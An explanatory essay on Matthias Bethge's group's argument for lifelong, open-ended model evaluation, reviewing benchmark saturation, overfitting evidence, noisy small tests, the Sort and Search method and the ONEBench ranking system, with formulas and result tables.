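# Matthias Bethge's case for open-ended and lifelong model evaluation

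## Why Bethge's group thinks fixed test sets mislead

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. Each item, such as an image with its label or a question with its answer, is called a sample. Most benchmarks are static, meaning their makers do not change the samples after publishing them, so anyone can compare a new model's score with an older model's. Matthias Bethge and his co-authors in Tübingen, Oxford and Cambridge think static benchmarks become less useful over time and mislead researchers. They want to test models on a growing pool of samples instead.

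Bethge holds a chair at the University of Tübingen that spans machine learning and computational neuroscience, and directs the Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In *Open-ended model evaluation & benchmarking*, a paragraph on the website of his research group, Bethge Lab, he writes that machine learning has arrived in a "post-dataset era". People use models on ever more data and tasks, and the criteria for judging them keep changing. Besides performance, these criteria now include safety, computing costs and contamination (test items in a model's training data). He concludes that the field needs tools for "lifelong/infinite benchmarking" and ways to open evaluation to more people.

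The paragraph offers no evidence, and its date is uncertain. It is dated February 2023 on the site, but the accompanying reading list includes papers from 2024. In *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) credit the phrase "post-dataset era" to a talk Alexei Efros gave at a machine learning conference in 2020.

### The argument

*Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers Bethge co-wrote on this subject, starts with the repeated use of test sets. Its example is CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories such as dogs and cats. One team after another tests its method on the same images and keeps whatever raises the score. Newcomers must then compete with methods already tuned to those images, which gives them a reason to tune theirs too. Even without cheating, this leads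 to adaptive overfitting, in which repeated tuning against a test produces gains that do not carry over to new data.

Ghosh and colleagues add a premise about foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and people then use for many tasks. The classic procedure splits one dataset into a training part and a test part, which presupposes that the task is known beforehand. Nobody knows a foundation model's tasks beforehand, and a fixed set of samples cannot probe abilities that turn up after the test has come out. A September 2026 example comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a test of whether models can turn recently discovered software flaws into working attacks. During the run, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which went beyond what the test was designed to measure.

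If both premises hold, a rising score gradually stops tracking the broader skill it once stood for. Ghosh and colleagues name contamination as a further threat, along with saturation, the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The remedy in both papers is to keep adding samples from many sources. Prabhu and colleagues expect the variety to make the test representative again. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to dilute the quirks that any single collection owes to the way its makers gathered it. (The group has since built Sort and Search, a method for testing cheaply on such a pool, and ONEBench, a system for ranking models from it.)

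One of these claims can be true while another is false. A test can saturate because models have mastered the task, and it may still rank models correctly even if they have all overfitted to it.

### Saturation

Models quickly approach the top scores on new benchmarks, and this is the easiest part of the case to document. MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, stopped being informative once models passed 90% on it. Phan and colleagues therefore collected 2,500 questions from subject experts for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which they meant to be the final closed-ended academic test of its kind. The best score in January 2025 was 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable because the later model could use tools and the early ones could not, but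 tools alone hardly explain such a large rise.

Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to a September 2026 article by the outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro then solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of the test. The test still separates weaker models from stronger ones, but it has almost no room left to measure further progress by the best models.

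Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 language benchmarks. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are within the noise and close to 0 when they differ clearly. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old.

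The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the size of each test with its square root before computing the standard error, which keeps a few enormous tests from dominating the results. Suppose a test has 10,000 samples, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. With an effective size of 100, the gap is 0.6 standard errors and the index is 0.70. With the full 10,000 samples, the gap is six standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the researchers repeated the analysis with real sizes, the ordering of benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so five models bunched together at 20% would count as saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues prefer to call that stagnation.

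In a joint regression, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets were worse at separating the top models. The trend with age is modest, and it is not statistically significant when age is considered alone. Hiding the test samples from developers made no visible difference, but the set included only four private benchmarks, so a real benefit could easily have been missed.

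Replacing a saturated test with a harder one, such as Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath, can help for a while. In September 2026, Humanity's Last Exam still separated the leading models in OpenAI's comparison, which scored from 57.2% to 65.0%, but FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted only fourteen months. Very hard questions are also scarce, which keeps such tests small. The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, by the count of the wiki systems-analysis.ru. A score of 97.6% on the other 41 means 40 solved, and each problem is worth 2.4 points. Every replacement also interrupts the record of scores, because someone must rerun older models on the new test to compare them with newer ones.

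Making a test harder doesn't make it broader, either. A harder mathematics test is no better than an easier one at measuring a model's safety or running costs, which Bethge lists among the criteria that matter now. This seems to be the stronger part of the group's case against simply replacing old tests with harder ones, since a growing pool of samples can also saturate. If contributors add easy samples, the best models will reach top scores on the pool too, and Prabhu and colleagues leave the search for difficult samples to later work. Saturation isn't always a fault, though. Akhtar and colleagues stress that on a valid test of a clearly defined skill, it can simply mean that models have learned the skill.

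### Overfitting and the order of models

A direct test of the premise about repeated tuning casts some doubt on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. Researchers had competed on both for nearly a decade. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them, and then tested a wide range of existing models on the new images.

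Accuracy fell for every model, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. That looks like adaptive overfitting. To see whether it was, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into parts. Write S for the old test set and D for the wider population of images it came from, S′ and D′ for their new counterparts, and L for the error rate on each. Then:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

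The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the advantage a model has on the old images because its makers tuned it to them. The second is the distribution gap. The new images may differ systematically from the old ones, even if the team copied the procedure carefully. The third is sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images, too small to matter here.

Determining which of the first two brackets explains the drop in accuracy requires comparing many models. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning were the cause, they should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line with a slope of 1.69, so a five-point lead on the old test became a lead of about eight and a half points on the new one. On ImageNet, the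 slope was 1.11. The order of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they showed that a small change in how images are selected can make them so. They drew three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images, varying only how often human annotators had picked each image as an example of its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set closest to the original in this respect, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the images that annotators picked most often.

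People often use benchmarks to rank models, either to choose one or to see whether a new method beats an old one. For those purposes, a drop that affects every model about equally does no harm, and a decade of tuning on ImageNet did little damage. Overfitting is still a problem when the score itself matters. A hospital needs to know how often a system will be wrong, so an unexpected loss of 11 points is serious. Ghosh and colleagues accept the point about rankings and cite Recht and colleagues as a reason to record rankings instead of raw scores. Their own system therefore relies on a result that undercuts the group's complaint about overfitting.

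Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might lower every model's score by roughly the same number of points, which their method would not detect. The ranking was also least reliable at the very top, where the best ImageNet model on the old images came third on the new ones and the fourth-best came first, though both scored 72.2%. A more serious doubt is whether the result applies to foundation models. The image classifiers had mostly learned from the same fixed training sets by similar methods, which Recht and colleagues suggest may have preserved the ranking. Developers of foundation models each choose their own training data, so contamination could favour one model over another and change the ranking.

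Evidence on contamination is patchy. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, which is the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and with so few Tier 4 problems, only a very large difference there would have been.

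OpenAI's own security tests look more like the ImageNet result. On ExploitBench, the company's new model scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might already have been exposed to these older software flaws, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. The scores on that version were 39.0% and 5.5%. The ranking stayed the same, but the predecessor scored nearly four-fifths as high as its successor on the old test and only about a seventh as high on the new one. Two models are too few to show a pattern, and the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Still, the old scores would have been little help in judging how much more dangerous the new model was, even though they ranked the two models correctly.

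### Small tests and noisy scores

Bethge's group has also looked for overfitting in language models, but first found that some tests have so few questions that one answer noticeably changes the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined the mathematics tests on which many teams had reported gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Two of these tests come from American school competitions. AIME'24 has 30 questions and AMC'23 has 40, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

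The researchers ran each of nine models 20 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the randomness in how a model writes its answer. They report that scores varied across seeds with standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, yet many published comparisons relied on a single run. Other choices that papers often leave out also affected scores. The same model's score on the same questions differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

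They then re-tested a larger group of models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for the small tests. Most of the gains disappeared for models derived from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that many teams had used as their starting point. The OpenRS team had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points, but on AIME'24 its three models now averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR was the exception. It scored 37.0%, and its gains held up on other tests. Reinforcement learning also gave clear improvements when teams applied it to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. These results cover small open models from early 2025, and the nine in the seed study had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They don't show how steady the scores of the much larger systems of late 2026 are.

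Most of this trouble comes from the tests being small, not from their being fixed. MATH500, a third test in the study, is also fixed but has 500 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's score varied across seeds by 4.8 points on AIME'24 and by 0.3 on MATH500. Using a bigger fixed test deals with the noise, and so does running the test ten times instead of once. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend ten runs for small tests. A growing pool of questions would also help, but only because it is large.

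AIME publishes new questions every year, so the researchers could compare models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 questions. LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on the 2024 questions, up from its base model's 20.7%. On the 2025 questions it scored 7.8%, and its base model 8.7%. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked solutions from a larger model, gained about 18 points over its starting point in both years. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the contrast as overfitting by the models trained with reinforcement learning. If they are right, overfitting inflated some models' scores more than others, so an old test can misrank models as well as overstate their ability. LIMR came first among the five models of its family on the 2024 questions and last on the 2025 ones. But all five found the 2025 questions harder, and their scores on them were within three points of each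 other, which is less than one question is worth.

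## Lifelong benchmarks and the Sort and Search method

Prabhu and colleagues define a lifelong benchmark as a collection of samples and a collection of models that both grow over time, together with three operations: adding a labelled sample, adding a model, and estimating every model's performance.

The simplest way to get these estimates is to run every model on every sample after each addition. The number of runs is then the number of samples times the number of models, so doubling both quadruples it. Storing old results avoids repeat runs, but each new model must still be run on every sample, and every existing model on each new sample. Sort and Search skips most of these runs and predicts their results instead.

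To try it out, the group built two pools from existing datasets. Lifelong-CIFAR10 has 1.69 million images in CIFAR-10's ten categories, and Lifelong-ImageNet has 1.98 million images in ImageNet's categories. Both include the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected. Roughly half of each pool is ordinary images degraded with noise, blur and the like. The rest includes photographs from search engines and computer-generated pictures.

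For Lifelong-CIFAR10, the group used 31,250 small networks from a collection made for research on automatic network design. Running them all on the full pool requires 53 billion predictions, which takes one GPU about 140 days. Lifelong-ImageNet has only 167 models, but they are much more varied, and running them takes one GPU about 40 days.

Neither pool grows. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that the two are "not truly lifelong" and serve mainly to test the method at large scale.

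### How the method works

The idea behind Sort and Search comes from computerized adaptive testing, which exams such as the GRE use to estimate a candidate's ability from a few questions out of a large bank. The method starts with a table of stored results, with a row for each model and a column for each sample. Each cell holds a 1 if the model got the sample right and a 0 if it didn't. The method then sorts the columns from the easiest sample to the hardest, based on how many models got each one right.

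A new model then runs on a small number of samples, spaced evenly along this order. If difficulty were the same for every model, the results would be a row of 1s followed by a row of 0s. Real results are messier, so the method looks for the cut-off that best separates solved from unsolved samples. It counts each 0 as −1, adds up the results from left to right, and cuts where the running sum is highest. Here is an example with eight samples:

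| Position, from easy to hard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum peaks at position 5, so the method predicts that the model solves the first five samples and fails the last three. Only the third prediction is wrong. The peak is always the best place to cut, because the number of errors equals the total number of 1s minus the running sum at the cut-off. Here, that is 4 − 3 = 1.

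The last step extends the cut-off to the whole pool. Five-eighths of Lifelong-ImageNet is about 1.24 million images, so the method would predict that the model gets the 1.24 million easiest images right and all the others wrong.

Adding a new sample works the same way with rows and columns swapped. The method sorts the models by accuracy, runs a few evenly spaced ones on the new sample, and finds the cut-off between models that fail it and models that solve it. The position of the cut-off shows how hard the sample is. Prabhu and colleagues tested this on about 500,000 images kept out of the sorting. Using 64 of the 31,250 models, they predicted which models would solve each image, and the predictions had an error rate below 15%.

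The search for a cut-off is exact for a given order of samples, but finding the best order is computationally intractable. As an approximation, the method sorts samples by how many models solved each one, which leaves many ties. With 50 models, there are only 51 possible counts, so the two million images of Lifelong-ImageNet would average about 39,000 per count.

### Predicting samples and predicting averages

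The cut-off in the example implies an accuracy of 62.5%, but the model solved only four of the eight samples, or 50%. Moving the cut-off to position 4 would give the right average but mispredict two samples instead of one. The cut-off that best predicts individual samples therefore does not always best predict the average.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a model solves 60% of the samples at every level of difficulty. The running sum then tends to rise to the end, and the method predicts that the model solves every sample. Testing more samples doesn't help, because the running sum keeps the same shape.

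A predicted average can be correct even when predictions for individual samples are wrong. In an example from Prabhu and colleagues, a model fails the first three of six samples and solves the last three. Predicting the reverse gives the correct average but is wrong on every sample. On their own pools, they found that a prediction with the correct overall accuracy could still be wrong on 40–50% of the samples. They therefore judge Sort and Search by the share of samples it predicts incorrectly. They also need sample-level results to fill in the table.

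Someone who only wants a model's average accuracy can more easily estimate it by testing the model on randomly chosen samples. With 2,048 samples, the estimate has a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points, however large the pool is. This method requires no sorting and doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved.

### Savings and accuracy

Prabhu and colleagues report that Sort and Search cut the compute needed for evaluation roughly a thousandfold, from 180 GPU days to five GPU hours. Each new model ran on 2,048 samples instead of nearly two million. The saving applies only to new models. The group first needed full results from 6,000 of the Lifelong-CIFAR10 models (19%) and 50 of the Lifelong-ImageNet models (30%) to rank the samples by difficulty. This step is needed only once, so it matters less as more models arrive. Sorting also works with fewer models, since using ten instead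 of 50 on Lifelong-ImageNet raised the error by only about two percentage points.

With 100 samples per model, Sort and Search got 15–17% of individual results wrong. Whether that is good depends on the model's accuracy. Guessing "all correct" is wrong 30% of the time for a model with 70% accuracy, about the best on Lifelong-ImageNet, and 90% of the time for one with 10% accuracy. Sort and Search clearly beats that guess, but for the weakest models "all wrong" would be a better guess, with an error of only 10%. An error of 15% would also be poor for a model with 95% accuracy, because "all correct" would be wrong only 5% of the time. In practice, Sort and Search should do about as well as that guess, since it can place the cut-off at the very end.

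An earlier version of the paper, *Lifelong Benchmarks* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024), corrected for lucky guesses with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model solves 90% of samples and the prediction marks a random 90% as solved, the two agree on 82% of samples by chance. An agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.70 for a model that solves half the samples. The revised paper instead reports the error without correcting for chance agreement, which makes its results harder to compare across models.

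The group also compared Sort and Search with a simpler method that finds the earlier model with the most similar results and copies its answers. Sort and Search reached its lowest error with about 1,000 samples, while the simpler method needed about 33,000. With 8,192 samples, the two methods' errors differed by one percentage point. The main benefit of sorting therefore seems to be that it needs fewer samples.

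The evidence on ranking is weaker. In the revised paper, Prabhu and colleagues compared the estimated and true rankings of 25,250 models on Lifelong-CIFAR10 and found a correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The earlier version reported correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy. Both results can be right if many of these small networks have nearly the same accuracy, so that tiny errors change their order. Prabhu and colleagues consider 0.5 high enough to make the method useful in practice, which seems generous when choosing between models with similar accuracy.

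### The single order of difficulty

Prabhu and colleagues split the errors into two parts to find out where they come from. The first is the gap between the cut-off from a few samples and the one they would get by running the model on the whole pool. This gap shrinks with more samples and practically vanishes after 100 to 1,000. The second is the error that remains even with the best cut-off. In the example above, no cut-off can reproduce the results because the model fails an easy sample and solves two harder ones.

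Nearly all of the remaining error is of the second kind. The group attributes it to using a single order of difficulty for all models. A more elaborate way of sorting tied samples lowered the error by only half a percentage point, so they suggest that future work use several orders, perhaps one for each cluster of similar models.

Prabhu and colleagues' own data give limited support to this idea. They compared the results of all 167 ImageNet models and found that every pair was positively correlated, with no clear groups of models that agreed among themselves but disagreed with the rest. Without such groups, separate orders won't help much. Some of the error may come from the quirks of individual models. The researchers caution that other tasks, such as image captioning, might produce clearer groups.

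*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) presents a more flexible alternative called TailoredBench. It first runs a new model on a small common set of samples, then picks the earlier models with the most similar results. It uses those models to choose further samples for the new one. The paper argues that new models often behave less like earlier ones than other prediction methods assume.

Another drawback of a single order, for a benchmark that is supposed to last, is that predicted results can't improve it. Each prediction follows the existing order exactly and so leaves it unchanged. This is why errors didn't build up when the group added models one after another and treated the predictions as real results. Unless someone runs newer models in full, which samples count as hard still depends on the oldest models' results. Samples that none of those models solved all tie for last place, even though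 a stronger model may solve some of them easily and others not at all.

### Predicting stronger models

Predictions from earlier models can be badly wrong for models that are better than existing ones, which are the models developers most want to test. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, colleagues of Bethge's at the Tübingen AI Center, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's average score from a small number of samples. They used 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 83 models on each, and gave every method a new model's results on only 50 samples.

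One experiment used earlier and new models chosen at random. Another used the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Random split | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
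| Average of a random sample, corrected by predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression, which learns from earlier models how results on the 50 samples relate to the full score, worked well when the new models resembled the old ones. When the new models were stronger, its error was almost three times that of a plain average. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) beat the plain average overall, and on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

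AIPW starts with the plain average and uses predictions only to correct for an unlucky choice of samples. For n samples out of a pool of N, the estimate is:

average on the n samples + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the rest − average prediction for the n samples)

The correction lowers the estimate if the predictions show that the chosen samples are easier than the rest. It should be close to zero on average if the predictions are worthless. For stronger models, AIPW reduced the error by an average of only 12.6% with 50 samples and 2.3% with 200.

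Zhang and colleagues also write that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many samples, even when the new models resemble the old ones. Their own average errors contradict this in the random split, where the plain average was off by 3.3 points with 100 samples and the best method was off by 2.7 with 50. The claim does hold for stronger models, where the plain average was off by 3.1 points with 100 samples and AIPW was off by 4.0 with 50.

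Sort and Search was not among the 11 methods, so these results don't show directly how it would perform. It may cope better than regression, because it takes only the order of difficulty from earlier models and sets the cut-off from the new model's own answers. But Prabhu and colleagues split their models at random, the easier of the two situations. They suggest letting the method reject models that don't fit the order, which would be a sensible safeguard, but they didn't build or test it.

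### Adaptive tests and newer methods

Sort and Search takes its inspiration from adaptive testing, but it isn't adaptive itself. It gives every model samples from the same evenly spaced positions, whatever the model's earlier answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose each question based on how the model has done so far. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses a formula from the design of school and university exams for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

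p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of θ and picks the question that gives the most information about θ. That information is a² × p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given a, it is highest when the model has an even chance of getting the question right, so stronger models get harder questions.

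Sort and Search can be seen as an extreme case of this formula. If a is very large, p jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as soon as ability exceeds difficulty, which produces a sharp cut-off. Fluid Benchmarking allows p to rise gradually, so an unexpected failure on an easy question doesn't necessarily mean the model of difficulty is wrong. It can also give little weight to questions that separate models poorly, many of which have wrong answer keys.

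The researchers estimated a and b from the results of 102 language models, then tested six other models on six benchmarks over the course of their training. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking gave steadier scores than random sampling while using a fiftieth as many questions, and its scores better predicted how models would rank on a related test. This is good evidence for adaptive testing during training, the study's subject, but it doesn't settle how well the method works for a new model stronger than all 102.

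Fluid Benchmarking also suggests that a single order of difficulty may be enough within a benchmark but not across different ones. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they described each model by several kinds of ability instead of one, and also when they used one scale of ability for all six benchmarks. For a lifelong benchmark that combines many sources, separate orders for different kinds of samples might be more useful than separate orders for groups of models.

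Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, reduced prediction errors further with a more flexible form of regression. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, which predicts scores on whole benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. Knowing which predictions are unreliable matters more for a growing pool, and these estimates would help with unusual new models if they work for those models too.

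Sort and Search needs a set of earlier models that have all run on every sample, which becomes harder to arrange as a pool grows. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that works with gaps in these results. It represents each model by its answers, in a way that allows comparisons between models that answered different questions.

### The missing test of overfitting

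The group proposed lifelong benchmarks to counter overfitting, but its experiments on the two pools measure compute and prediction error, not whether the benchmarks reduce overfitting. Testing this would require developers to tune one set of models against a fixed test and another against a growing pool, then compare the two sets on new data.

Prabhu and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2024. In the abstract published in the proceedings, they describe lifelong benchmarks as "reducing overfitting" and as a "robust, practical solution" to "benchmark exhaustion". In the revised paper's abstract, they drop both claims and say only that they seek to mitigate the problem, a more cautious description that fits the evidence better.

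These pools may also not resist tuning. More than half of Lifelong-CIFAR10 consists of degraded copies of the original CIFAR-10 test images, which researchers had already tuned their models to. Because Sort and Search picks samples at fixed intervals along a fixed order, every new model gets the same 2,000 or so images until someone adds more, and developers who test repeatedly could overfit to them. Picking the samples at random each time would largely avoid this problem, and the group found that random sampling works about as well unless the number of samples is very small.

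## ONEBench: ranking models from incomplete and mixed results

Sort and Search requires that every result is either right or wrong, and that some earlier models have run on every sample. Both conditions are easy to meet with image classifiers, but foundation models rarely meet either. They translate, summarise and chat as well as answer questions, and these tasks are scored in different ways. There are also so many benchmarks that nobody runs every model on all of them. Ghosh and colleagues built ONEBench (short for Open-Ended Benchmarking) to rank models from these mixed and incomplete results, and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025.

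### One pool from many benchmarks

The group pooled individual samples from existing benchmarks, along with models' results on each one. ONEBench-LLM, the pool for language models, has about 35,000 samples from 13 datasets on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. The samples come from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two projects that run many models on a set of benchmarks and publish rankings. The pool also includes 51,000 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. ONEBench-LMM, for models that handle images as well as text, has about 540,000 samples from two similar projects, VHELM and LMMs-Eval, plus its own set of pairwise comparisons.

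Such a pool requires benchmark makers to share their results for each sample. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should do so routinely and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 samples.

Mixing benchmarks raises two problems. First, the scores are of different kinds. An answer to a medical question is right or wrong, a translation gets a number for its overlap with a reference translation, and a chat comparison only shows which model won. An average of all three would mean little. Second, different models have run on different samples. If one model scores 90% on easy questions and another scores 60% on hard ones, those averages don't show which model is better.

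### Samples as voters

Ghosh and colleagues use each sample to rank the models tested on it, from the best result to the worst, and treat that ranking as a vote. If three models' translations of a sentence score 0.41, 0.35 and 0.20, only their order counts, so the kind of score no longer matters. A model isn't penalized for being tested on hard samples, because the method compares it only with models tested on the same samples.

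To combine the votes, the group uses the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, and derives from these the probability of any ranking. If the models in a ranking have strengths γ₁, γ₂, …, γₘ, from first place to last, the probability of that ranking is:

γ₁/(γ₁ + … + γₘ) × γ₂/(γ₂ + … + γₘ) × … × γₘ₋₁/(γₘ₋₁ + γₘ)

This is like a series of lotteries. The first picks the winner, with each model's chance proportional to its strength, and the next picks the runner-up from the remaining models.

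Suppose models A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 3/6, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/3. A also finishes ahead of B in the rankings A, C, B (probability 1/6) and C, A, B (probability 1/10). Adding the three probabilities gives A a 3/5 chance of beating B. This equals 3/(3 + 2), so C's strength makes no difference. For two competitors, the formula is called the Bradley-Terry model.

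Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues write that the data determine the scores up to "an arbitrary additive constant", and they fix this constant by giving a baseline model, such as one that guesses at random, a score of zero. An additive constant makes sense only if the scores are the logarithms of the strengths. Multiplying every strength by ten adds the same amount to every logarithm and leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas adding ten to every strength would cut A's chance of beating B from 3/5 to 13/25.

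### Estimating the strengths

The method estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that make the observed rankings most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. In practice, the group splits the rankings into pairs. If A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting ratio of A's strength to B's is 3 to 2. If B beats C in two-thirds of their comparisons, the ratio of B's strength to C's is 2 to 1. A is then three times as strong as C, so the method predicts that A would beat C three times out of four, even if the two have never run on the same sample.

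The method can't rank all the models together unless comparisons link them. Suppose A has been compared only with B, and C only with D. Multiplying the strengths of C and D by a thousand would fit the results just as well, so we can't tell from the results whether C is better than A. If a model has won every comparison, its estimated strength also grows without limit, because a higher value always fits its record better. The method therefore needs a chain of wins leading from every model to every other.

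In ONEBench-LLM, the links between HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard include two shared datasets and several shared models, such as phi-2 and Gemma 7B. Ghosh and colleagues cite theory showing that when comparisons are random, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of models. But benchmark makers don't choose models at random, and two groups of models with few links between them could be hard to rank relative to each other.

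### What ranks leave out

A ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one. It also doesn't show how well the models perform overall, since the order can be the same whether the best model solves 20% of the samples or 95%. Anyone who needs an error rate has to go back to the scores.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the loss, but point out that ranks can work better in practice because numerical scores are often badly calibrated, even within a single metric. They also cite the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found.

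Ties are another difficulty. If two models solve 80% and 70% of a set of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they get the same result on 62% of the questions. The stronger model wins on 24% and loses on 14%, so it wins 63% of the contests that have a winner. Ghosh and colleagues record ties in their notation, but their formula has no term for them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model poorly suited to language models for this reason, and describes the Davidson model, an extension with an extra parameter for ties.

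### Tests on four leaderboards

To test the method, Ghosh and colleagues ranked the models on each of the four leaderboards and compared each ranking with the ranking by average score. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. They also tried four other methods. Elo, the chess rating system, adjusts ratings after each win or loss. The Borda count gives a model points for every competitor it beats on a sample. The Dowdall system gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. LMArena's method fits Bradley-Terry strengths to pairwise comparisons.

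| Leaderboard | Elo | Borda count | Dowdall system | LMArena's method | ONEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VHELM | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

ONEBench's method agreed most closely with the averages on three leaderboards and tied with the Dowdall system on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its lead was small on HELM and larger on VHELM and LMMs-Eval, where the results are more mixed and less complete. LMMs-Eval has only 14 models, or 91 pairs. ONEBench's tau of 0.64 there means that it orders about 16 pairs differently from the averages, compared with about 26 for LMArena's method, so the large gap in tau comes from roughly ten pairs.

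It isn't clear why ONEBench did better than LMArena's method. Ghosh and colleagues credit their decision to avoid Elo's assumptions, which they think don't apply to foundation models. But they use the pairwise version of Plackett-Luce, and Bowyer and colleagues note that this is the Bradley-Terry model, the same one LMArena uses. The difference must come from something else, perhaps how each program turns results into pairs.

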